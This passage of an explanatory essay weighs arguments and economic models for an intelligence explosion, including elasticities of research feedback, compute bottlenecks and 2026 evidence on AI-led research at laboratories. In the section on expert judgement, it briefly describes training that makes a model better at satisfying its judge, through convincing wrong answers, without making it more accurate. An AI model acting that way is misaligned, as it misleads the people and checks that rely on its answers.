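The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people can build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis holds, that machine can build one 21 per cent more intelligent than people, the third machine reaches 33 per cent, and the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as people. The thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence. If each gain is instead half the previous one, the process soon levels off.

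As evidence, Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that Turing was only slightly better at design, but Turing helped create the computer and the average person would have created nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single example from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also argues that it confuses intelligence with the ability to design a computer, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design one. Thorstad adds that Turing's machines couldn't design anything themselves. These objections leave the thesis with little support, although they don't show that it is false.

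The AI researcher François Chollet objected that AI is designed by a whole civilisation, with its books, computers and science, and not by individual minds. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) quotes his essay at length in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet argued that intelligence develops in a particular body, environment and culture. He said that a clever person who grew up alone in the jungle would achieve very little, and that people with extremely high IQs don't achieve proportionally more than everyone else. In his view, a somewhat smarter AI would contribute to civilisation's collective work, as people do, but couldn't build its own successor.

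Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees also depend on their environment, but humans still became far more capable. All humans have nearly the same kind of brain, so we can learn little from their differences about what a much larger or faster mind could do. He also imagined AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but still have to wait for experiments. Progress might then be only fifty times faster, which would still be an enormous change.

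Chollet's point about civilisation holds in a weaker form. AI research needs chips, electricity and experiments, which a program can't supply just by thinking. But AI systems could take over more and more of the collective work. His argument therefore applies mainly to an intelligence explosion inside a single machine, and much less to one involving millions of AI workers and the companies that run them.

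### Do the returns hold up?

Even if better designers build better machines, the loop stalls if improvements become too hard to find. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed this as a ratio:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of improvement. If optimisation power doubles while recalcitrance triples, progress slows by a third. A self-improving system increases optimisation power by adding its own effort, so most of the dispute is about recalcitrance.

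Bostrom gave several reasons to expect recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, to be low. For example, an AI might learn from much more data, run on more hardware, or need only one decisive insight about software. Thorstad agrees that more data and hardware would help, but sees no reason to think they would help enough, and he considers the hope for a decisive insight unsupported by evidence.

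In Bostrom's most dramatic model, recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, falls as its intelligence rises. Intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18. Bostrom based this on the history of computing, assuming that roughly constant effort had doubled capacity about every 18 months. But Thorstad points out that the research needed to keep chips improving at the same rate grew about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

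In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats self-improvement as a kind of investment. An AI uses its thinking to become smarter, which gives it more or better thinking to reinvest. He compares this to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, where each neutron led on average to $k = 1.0006$ new ones. A chain reaction grows if $k$ is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

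The delay between steps matters as much as the return from each one. The Chicago reaction took two minutes to double because it couldn't sustain itself without the roughly 0.6 per cent of its neutrons that emerged late. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same $k$, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI would improve much more slowly if it had to wait for a new chip factory at each step than if it could rewrite its own software.

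Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes:

- In a fizzle, each equal step forward takes many times more computing power than the last, so the returns soon run out.
- In a combustion, AI speeds up the growth of the world economy, but no single system improves much faster than the rest.
- In an explosion, an AI reinvests its gains in a larger, faster or better-designed mind, which people have never been able to do with their own brains.

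He bases his argument for an intelligence explosion partly on human evolution, which did not seem to need exponentially more time for each large gain in intelligence. He also says nobody yet understands the returns well enough to calculate them.

Thorstad's evidence suggests that self-improvement would stop short of superintelligence. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s the same amount led to fewer than one. He sees no reason why artificial researchers would escape this, because the problems themselves get harder. But a drug company has to find its extra researchers elsewhere, whereas progress in AI can itself provide more and better ones. The outcome therefore depends on whether the difficulty of the problems or the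 research effort grows faster.

Thorstad also objects that there may be bottlenecks. If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays as slow as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. Yudkowsky replies that an intelligent system, unlike a pile of uranium, can look for a way around an obstacle, though this helps only if one exists. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines one possible way around, in which better software alone sustains the acceleration on a constant amount of hardware. Hutter thought an explosion on fixed hardware was implausible, even with better algorithms. A bottleneck that slows progress doesn't necessarily end it, so it is a stronger objection to an explosion than to superintelligence arriving gradually.

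Thorstad also observes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in tasks such as chess, Go and weather prediction. This pattern depends partly on the scale used to measure the gains. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is exponential growth in the odds. Chalmers concedes that his argument can succeed or fail depending on how intelligence is measured. The gains matter if they are large enough to change what the system can do.

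How long the growth must last depends on the level of intelligence it has to reach. Thorstad mainly disputes the prediction that AI will quickly become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. He notes that a famous model from 1960 extrapolated past population growth to predict an infinite world population by 2026. In IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel argue that Good was more concerned with how an explosion begins than with how far it goes. A much shorter period of growth might be enough for AI to exceed the best humans in nearly every field, which some definitions count as superintelligence.

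AI researchers haven't agreed on an answer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey that asked them about the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The typical respondent gave this argument a 41 to 60 per cent chance of being broadly correct, about the same as in 2016.

### Would anyone see it happen?

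If AIs doing research took two years to double the speed of computers, and then ran on the faster computers, the next doubling would take one year and the one after that six months. In theory, the speed would become infinite after four years. Hutter argues that this speed explosion would not necessarily be an intelligence explosion.

He imagines a society of simulated people on computers that keep getting faster. If their whole world speeds up with them, the only change they notice is that the world outside seems to slow down. People outside see the simulated society change faster and faster. For a while they can record it and study it in slow motion, but eventually they can't keep up. Its messages may also become so compressed that they look like random noise. So neither group would clearly see intelligence rising.

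This is a good reason not to define an explosion by what somebody would notice, but a weaker reason to doubt that one could happen, because the results might still reach the outside world. A society that did a thousand years of research in one year could transform medicine even if its members were no cleverer than today's scientists. Chalmers says that a modest rise in intelligence combined with a large rise in speed would have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

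### How can a learner surpass its teacher?

The expenses assistant and the other systems that learn from corrections are far less capable than the machines in these arguments. To match those machines, a system would have to surpass the experts who correct it, apply its gains to other fields and get better at improving itself.

A self-improving system can surpass an expert who recognises good work but can't always produce it. Suppose a teacher can solve 30 per cent of a set of hard problems but can always tell whether a solution is right. A student has a 10 per cent chance of success on each attempt at a problem, and makes 20 independent attempts. The chance that at least one is right is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88 per cent. The student then learns from the solutions the teacher marks as right. This method exploits the generation-verification gap, because the student comes up with the solutions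 and the teacher only has to judge them.

A learner can also combine what several teachers know. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on text by 100 simulated experts, each of whom was right about only 20 per cent of the facts. The model's most likely answers were right more than 80 per cent of the time, because the experts' mistakes were scattered over many wrong answers and the right answer was usually the most common one. A model can also do better than its experts if those who know a subject best write the most about it, or if it combines two facts that no single expert knew both of. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained on chess games could sometimes outplay everyone in its training data. But a model also learns any misconception that its teachers share.

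A teacher that judges only the final result leaves the student free to find a new method, but one that corrects every step may not. *VISTA* (2026) describes a teacher model that has seen a reference solution and guides a student model that hasn't. When the student takes a reasonable first step towards a different solution, the teacher may assign that step a very low probability, and training then makes the student less likely to repeat it.

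Some students surpass such teachers. In *A Stronger Teacher Within* (2026), one student model averaged 36.2 on mathematics tests, while its teacher, built from the same model, averaged 35.3. In *Residual Advantage* (2026), training with a verifier alone raised students' scores by 12 to 15 points. Adding a teacher's guidance raised them further, but the best student with 4 billion weights still scored 5.4 points below its larger teacher.

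### What if something other than an expert can check the answer?

In Go, the rules determine who has won, so nobody has to understand a move to find out whether it worked. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo had learned from a large collection of human games. In 2017, its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with none and played against itself. According to MIRI, it was far better than any human after three days. By learning from the result of each game, it became better than any expert could have taught it to be.

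Mathematics has a similar check, because people can find a faulty step in a proof without knowing how to repair it. In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof of the conjecture in 2019 but withdrew it after another mathematician found an apparently fatal flaw in one step. The conjecture implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question about data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs.

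AI has begun to solve problems of this kind. In August, Aaronson (2026) reported that an internal OpenAI model had solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including one that his colleague Henry Yuen had worked on as a student.

A proof checker such as Lean can verify every logical step of a proof written in its language, but a person still has to make sure that the statement in Lean expresses the problem mathematicians care about. The ten solutions are evidence that AI can go beyond what experts have managed, but not that the model got there by learning from its own errors or became any better at improving itself.

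### Where does expert judgement remain the limit?

Many answers can't be checked against a rulebook or with a proof checker. Suppose a pathologist diagnoses 950 of 1,000 cases correctly and always makes the same mistake in the other 50. A test based on the pathologist's answers would give a perfect program a score of 950 and a program that copies the pathologist a score of 1,000, so it would reject the better program. Asking other pathologists doesn't help if they have all learned the same wrong rule.

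Past this point, training can make the program better at satisfying the expert without making it more accurate. Zhou's experiment with convincing wrong answers showed how this can happen when the judge is a model, and people can presumably be persuaded in similar ways.

An outside check can raise the limit. The pathologist might learn from a later biopsy that the program was right, or divide a difficult judgement into parts that laboratory tests can settle. Such evidence is often slow or expensive to get, and sometimes it doesn't exist. For example, no test can establish within a week whether a thirty-year economic policy is wise. A self-improving system could therefore move far ahead of people in mathematics and programming while staying close to the best human judgement in fields such as economic policy.

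### Do gains carry over to other fields?

AlphaGo Zero's skill was useless outside Go, but recent systems are much broader. The ten problems Aaronson described include questions about quantum games, abstract groups and the difficulty of finding nearby points in a lattice. These subjects are far apart for a human specialist, but they all allow proofs.

A training method can also fail when researchers move it to a new kind of task. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a model with 4 billion weights roughly doubled its score on a new exam after practising on tasks that it had set itself and a program had checked. But the researchers found no clear benefit when they tried the approach on software projects. A model trained on a larger model's successful work solved an average of 23 out of 46 tasks, up from 20 before training, and the difference could easily be chance. The small amount of training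 data or faults in the harness may explain the result, so it doesn't show that the method can't work on software projects.

Chalmers argues that an AI may need only one kind of skill at first, because an AI that is good at designing systems could design ones that are skilled in other fields. For example, an AI that became better only at programming might write a program that learns medicine. But that program would still need patient data and a reliable way to check its diagnoses, and better programming doesn't automatically provide either.

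### Does a better performer become a better improver?

Three days of training made AlphaGo Zero vastly better at Go but did not change its learning algorithm, which people had written. It became no better at designing programs that learn Go. A system can therefore surpass every expert in its field without taking part in the loop that Good described.

Coding agents are a more promising starting point because they can work on the kind of software they are made of. A few swap tests have found that an improver got better, but none has shown gains that keep growing. Chalmers notes that such a loop need not start at human level. A system with modest general ability could in principle reach superintelligence if it could design a significantly better successor, and that successor could do the same. In 2010, he thought people were the clearest example of a system that could design such a successor,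 because they might build AI, and he wasn't sure that anything less intelligent could.

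## When does the feedback grow and when does it fade?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show that an intelligence explosion might not follow the first ultraintelligent machine, even if AI could do every part of AI research. Good had written that one "unquestionably" would. Cunningham and colleagues also calculate how strong the feedback must be to outpace the growing difficulty of new discoveries.

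### Adding up the feedback

In the model, $A$ is the efficiency of AI algorithms. $A$ doubles if a new training method reaches the same capability with half the computing power ("compute"). The rate of discovery, $dA/dt$, is how much $A$ rises per year.

Better algorithms directly affect the rate of further discoveries, because each discovery gives researchers something to build on but also uses up one of the easier finds. They also make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds more algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input.

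Suppose the algorithms improve by 1 per cent. The direct effect changes the rate of discovery by $d$ per cent. Meanwhile, AI becomes $c$ per cent more capable, and each per cent of capability raises the rate of discovery by $h$ per cent, so this path adds $c \times h$. The total is

$$E = d + c\,h$$

The growth rate of $A$ is $dA/dt$ divided by $A$. When $A$ rises by 1 per cent, the growth rate rises only if $dA/dt$ goes up by more than 1 per cent. So if $E$ is above 1, growth keeps speeding up even with no added researchers or compute. If $E$ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If $E$ is below 1, the algorithms still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year.

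With invented values of $d = 0.4$, $c = 0.5$ and $h = 0.8$, the total is 0.8 and progress slows. If AI became twice as helpful to researchers, $h$ would be 1.6 and the total would be 1.2, so progress would speed up.

There is no agreed way to measure capability, but this matters less here than in Chalmers's argument. If we used a scale on which every percentage gain in capability was twice as large, $c$ would double and $h$ would halve, so their product would stay the same.

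In industries such as farming and semiconductors, the direct elasticity is well below 1, so steady growth has required more and more research. Cunningham and colleagues report that estimates for software and AI algorithms are also below 1 when further feedback is excluded. Any acceleration would therefore have to come from the path through AI or from the money that better AI brings in.

### Why the early data look alike

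Here is an illustrative calculation in which growth follows $dA/dt = A^E$, $A$ is 1 at the start, and time is in years.

| Time | $E = 0.8$ | $E = 1$ | $E = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a year | 1.61 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| Two years | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| Five years | 32 | 148 | infinite |

After six months, the fastest case is only 5 per cent ahead of the slowest. Real measurements are much too rough to detect such a gap. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for how fast algorithms improve across the whole process of building a model.

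The infinity arises for the same reason as in Hutter's speed explosion: each doubling takes less time than the one before (about 13 per cent less when $E$ is 1.2). Efficiency can't actually become infinite, so $E$ would have to fall before then. The table also shows that efficiency can rise dramatically even when each doubling takes longer than the last. With $E$ at 0.8, the algorithms become 32 times as efficient in five years.

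### How acceleration can begin and end

An elasticity can fall because AI helps with only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that depends on two algorithms, of which AI can improve only one. Progress accelerates until the other becomes a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad described. They call this a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster. An acceleration could also be limited to the skills that AI research needs.

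Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the rise and fall of the feedback with a single ratio:

$$R = \frac{\chi\, a}{\sigma}$$

Here $a$ is how strongly more capable AI would raise the productivity of later research if every gain were put to use, and $\chi$ is the share of this effect that survives the development pipeline. That share falls when an AI-designed training method fails its evaluation, waits months for a reviewer, or never makes it into the next model. The term $\sigma$ is how fast research gets harder as capability advances. The effects of a gain grow from round to round if $R$ is above 1 and die away if it is below 1, as in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor.

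This is closely related to the condition on $E$. On a common scale, $\chi a$ corresponds to $c \times h$ and $\sigma$ to $1 - d$. The invented example with $E = 1.2$ therefore has $R = 0.8/0.6$, or 1.33.

Burtsev sets today's capability at $x = 0$ and the limit of the current approach to AI at $x = 1$. In the main scenarios, research gets harder according to

$$\sigma = \frac{2}{1 - x}$$

Suppose $a$ is 3 and $\chi$ is 0.8. At $x = 0$, $\sigma$ is 2 and $R$ is 1.2, so gains build on each other. The acceleration ends at about $x = 0.17$, and by $x = 0.5$, $\sigma$ has doubled to 4 and $R$ has fallen to 0.6, although AI remains just as helpful to researchers.

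Keeping $\chi$ fixed is a simplification, because in Burtsev's scenarios it rises with capability, from 0.5 towards 1. With $a = 3$, $R$ then starts at 0.75, passes 1 at about $x = 0.11$, peaks at 1.06 and drops below 1 again at about $x = 0.3$. A scientific breakthrough could move the limit outwards and start another episode.

The next table shows how long some of these scenarios take to reach $x = 0.5$, which Burtsev labels human-level general AI, and $x = 0.8$, labelled superintelligence.

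| Strength of AI's effect on research ($a$) | Years to $x = 0.5$ | Years to $x = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Burtsev chose the values to illustrate the model, not to forecast dates. The scenarios can't show whether superintelligence is possible, because they assume it can be reached. They do show that feedback can have a large effect without sustaining itself. With $a = 0.5$, $R$ never reaches 1, yet superintelligence arrives 22 years sooner than without feedback. With $a = 3$, the acceleration ends well before $x = 0.5$, but the lead it created remains.

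### Waiting for the next model, and borrowing from other laboratories

A discovery contributes to the feedback only after a laboratory has built it into a new model and put that model to work. If this takes $\tau$ years, an initial advantage can grow at a rate of at most

$$\frac{\ln R}{\tau}$$

per year, however many researchers and chips the laboratory has. With $R = 1.2$ and a delay of six months, the advantage grows by at most 20 per cent per cycle, or 44 per cent a year. Halving the delay would let it roughly double each year. The delay doesn't affect whether $R$ is above 1, so a laboratory could pass the threshold long before anyone noticed.

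Training runs cause much of the delay, but they could get shorter. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) give the example of a 30-fold gain in training efficiency, which a laboratory could divide between a threefold cut in training time and a tenfold increase in the size of the system. If the first run took two months and each later run took 90 per cent as long as the one before, even an endless series of runs would be over in 20 months. But efficiency gains used to shorten training can't also be used to increase capability, so progress accelerates less from one run to the next.

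Laboratories also learn from each other. Suppose every unit of progress at one laboratory leads to another 0.7 units there and 0.4 units at a rival, and vice versa. Each laboratory's gains would fade on their own, because its ratio is only 0.7, but together the two turn one unit into 1.1 units in the next cycle and 1.21 in the one after. Burtsev's general version replaces $R$ with a table of these numbers for all the laboratories, and uses the table's largest eigenvalue (1.1 in this example) as the ratio for the whole network.

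In Burtsev's simulations, laboratories that shared freely took 2.8 years to go from human-level AI to superintelligence, while more secretive ones took 6.1 years despite putting in more effort. The simulations differ in several respects at once, so they illustrate how openness could speed progress but are not evidence that it would. They do suggest that measuring feedback within one company could miss an acceleration across the industry.

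### Could better software be enough?

Eth and Davidson consider what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. If software became twice as efficient, the same chips could run twice as many AI researchers. They ask whether this larger workforce would double efficiency again in less time.

Eth and Davidson's answer depends on $r$, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If $r$ is above 1, each doubling of the software adds more than enough research effort to produce the next, and progress accelerates. They call this a software intelligence explosion. In the earlier notation, $r$ is the effect of research effort on the rate of discovery, divided by $1 - d$.

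One advantage of $r$ is that researchers can estimate it before AI takes over their work, by comparing past software gains with the growth of human research. Eth and Davidson use estimates from the research group Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of $r$ |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
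| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson consider the estimate for image recognition the most relevant, though its range of 0.8 to 2.4 includes values on both sides of the threshold. They adjust it upwards because the data cover only the efficiency of training, and leave out new abilities and improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning and better tools. They think accounting for each of these omissions could double $r$, and arrive at a best guess of about 1 to 4. They then reduce it to about 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had more hardware every year and the AI researchers in this scenario would not.

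One forecast puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30 to 60 per cent, assuming hardware stays fixed and people don't intervene. Much of this forecast rests on judgement, because the adjustments are as large as the starting number.

Progress could be fast even if $r$ fell short of the threshold. If $r$ were 0.9 and the first doubling took three days, software would still double about 30 times in the first year. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI capacity currently doubles about six times a year, including gains from hardware.

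### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

The most disputed step is the adjustment for fixed hardware. AI researchers find out what works by training models, so a million AI researchers sharing one small cluster of chips would spend most of their time waiting to use it.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how well one input can replace another. Suppose research labour becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to compute, and a laboratory seeking the same results at the lowest cost then uses 2 per cent more labour per unit of compute. The elasticity is 2. If compute stays fixed, extra researchers can keep raising output when the elasticity is above 1 (the inputs are substitutes), but output approaches a ceiling when it is below 1 (they are complements).

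Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show how much depends on this number. If labour and compute are complements, adding more AI researchers eventually contributes almost nothing. In the elasticity condition, $h$ falls towards zero and only the direct effect $d$ remains. An explosion would then require $d$ above 1, but in that case a constant number of human researchers could already produce one. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

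They estimated the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got two incompatible answers:

- When they treated compute itself as the input, the elasticity was 2.58. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories had increased their compute per employee by more than the change in price.
- When they treated the number of experiments near the size of the largest models as the input, it was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make labour and experiments perfect complements. Models had grown so fast that each large experiment became more expensive relative to wages, and laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on experiments.

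The data are too weak to settle which is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments used 90 per cent of research and development compute and final training runs used only 10 per cent. The two sources may define training differently, but the gap between them shows how uncertain the assumption is.

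### How high is the ceiling?

Even if there is a ceiling, progress might accelerate enormously before reaching it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates how much faster software could improve with unlimited AI researchers and today's compute, giving labour and compute equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
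| 0.50 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | about 100 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 | no limit |

A study of American factories found an elasticity of about 0.7, which would limit the speed-up to five or six times. Epoch AI researchers used this figure to argue that a software explosion would soon end. Forethought replies that factory data is weak evidence here, because the ratio of labour to capital in such studies varies by only about a factor of two, while an explosion could increase AI labour many thousandfold. The factory figures also describe the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster.

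Forethought also argues that compute matters only because it lets laboratories run experiments, and that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. If training a model of a given ability takes half the compute, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments of that kind on the same chips. A sceptic could answer that the useful experiments are those close to the size of the largest models, and that these won't need less compute if the largest models keep growing. Forethought points out that laboratories can run far fewer of these experiments than they could a decade ago, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

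This is a good argument against the strictest version of the bottleneck, but it assumes that lessons from small experiments apply to large models. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But predicting how a known method will perform at a larger scale is easier than finding out whether a new method works there at all. Cunningham and colleagues also cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models (2.5-fold a year) than for small ones (1.5-fold). If the best discoveries are useful only with more compute, AI researchers on fixed hardware may struggle to find or use them.

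Forethought's best guess for the elasticity is between 0.83 and 1, mainly because it finds a maximum speed-up of less than ten times implausible when researchers could save compute in so many ways, such as designing experiments better or stopping failing ones early. Forethought is inferring the elasticity from a hunch about the maximum speed-up, so people who expect a low maximum have no reason to accept the estimate. It gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that better software would increase effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware. Eth and Davidson forecast a much less specific event, so the two probabilities aren't directly comparable.

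### Later replies

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, take the intermediate case, where the elasticity is exactly 1. There is no ceiling in that case, but compute still matters in proportion to its share of research spending. They put this share at about two thirds for OpenAI. If compute stays fixed and only labour grows, the relevant return is then

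$$r_{\text{fixed compute}} = \left(1 - \tfrac{2}{3}\right) r$$

Their central estimate of $r$ for language models is 1.89, which falls to 0.63 when divided by three. They conclude that this adjustment puts all their estimates below 1, although the upper end of the range for language models, 3.21, would still be 1.07.

Eth and Davidson roughly halve $r$ to allow for fixed hardware, while Ho and Whitfill divide it by three. The two pairs also start from different values, because Eth and Davidson had already raised theirs to include new abilities and improvements made after training. Neither pair's data can settle these choices. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that counting papers or a company's staff misses ideas borrowed from elsewhere, which could make the true $r$ higher than it appears. But they also say the usual formula overstates how much research can happen at once, because some discoveries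 depend on earlier ones. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring each team's progress.

Whitfill also worked on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, so these sources are not entirely independent. In a note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham give several reasons why an acceleration might fade, but they find overwhelming evidence for none of them. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

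These estimates all hold compute fixed, but laboratories would probably keep buying more. More capable AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for the chips and data that make AI more capable still. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop could push the total feedback over the threshold even if the algorithmic loop alone fell short. They expect the economic loop to be slower, and it depends on electricity, capital and political permission to build data centres.

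In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) questions whether enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one, as most earlier work assumes. That assumption implies that enough first-year computing students would do better AI research than the person who led the development of the first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research AI gets out of each unit of compute on those tasks.

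The feedback grows only if AI's efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, progress comes to depend on the tasks that still need people. If only capability improves, the same compute has to cover more tasks, and the AI workforce never grows. AI does not have to take over every task, as long as the share that needs people keeps shrinking quickly.

Each condition has its own return, and both returns must be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the yearly logarithmic growth in AI's efficiency on fixed tasks (0.92) by the growth in laboratory staff, measured the same way (0.86), and gets 1.07. For capability, the central estimate is 3.45, based partly on the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of simulations that varied the inputs within plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability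 of an explosion, because the data are noisy and come from past AI development.

The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so it doesn't resolve the dispute over bottlenecks. If research input included compute as well as staff, it would have grown at a rate of about 1.15 a year by Ho and Whitfill's figures, and the efficiency return would drop to 0.8. This is a rough combination of two papers, but it shows how easily the estimate can fall below the threshold.

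How fast AI becomes more efficient accounts for more of Tadepalli's uncertainty than all the other inputs combined. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth did.

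## How strong is the feedback in AI laboratories now?

The estimates of the return on research come mostly from years when people did nearly all the work. AI companies now use their own models for much of it, so one can look for the feedback there. Much of the evidence is about Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

### Eight times as much code

In June 2026, Favaro and Clark reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its software. Each contributor merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In a staff survey that March, the median respondent reported that using AI had quadrupled their output.

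The survey figure is the weakest of these. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that a staff survey in it provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. People also misjudge their own speed. Kwa (2026) recounts that experienced programmers in an early-2025 METR trial thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, when it had made them about 20 per cent slower.

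Lines of code are easier to count, but research also involves choosing questions, running experiments and interpreting results. Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimates how much more research a person gets done from the amount of code they produce:

$$\text{researcher uplift} = M^{\beta}$$

Here $M$ is the increase in code and $\beta$ is the share of working time spent coding before AI. If $M$ is 8 and $\beta$ is one half, the uplift is 2.8, assuming AI helps with nothing else. The result stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 under a wide range of assumptions about how easily extra code can substitute for other work.

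The new code may also be worth less per line. In the METR trial, programmers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If that applied at Anthropic, the real increase in code would be 4.4-fold and the uplift about 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase, because output rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level when AI was already writing most of the code. But some of the extra output is material that researchers would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other. Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

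When researchers work 2.5 times as fast but share the same chips, research as a whole speeds up by less than that. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that, with compute fixed, research speed rises with labour to the power of 0.55, so an uplift of 2.5 makes research about 1.7 times as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic held a similar view in August, when it considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast.

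### When AI leads the work

In September, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of its model research and development. This figure is more relevant to the strength of the feedback than a count of code, but leading a piece of work can involve much less than doing it alone. The figure also doesn't show how much faster the work went, since a project led by Claude could take as long as one led by a person.

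In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's data by the writer Benjamin Todd. It projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research will be close to fully automated by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the first quarter of the work was, which seems doubtful if Anthropic started with the easiest tasks.

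September 2026 was also OpenAI's target date for an automated "research intern". The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028 and that the company says it is making strong progress. The terms "research intern" and "AI researcher" describe what a company hopes to build and don't measure how much the system speeds up research.

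Cunningham and colleagues cite two more informative figures. Favaro and Clark compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers and found that Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The first figure suggests that AI is improving at judgement as well as coding. The second shows that OpenAI finds the models worth running, but the share may have started out tiny, and it measures an input to research rather than the output.

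### Fifteen per cent per point

Cunningham and colleagues use figures like these to test whether the feedback is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, for example. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

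$$\rho \times g \times s > 1$$

where $\rho$ is the return on research, $g$ is the proportional gain in research effort from one more ECI point, and $s$ is the number of points gained from a given improvement in algorithms.

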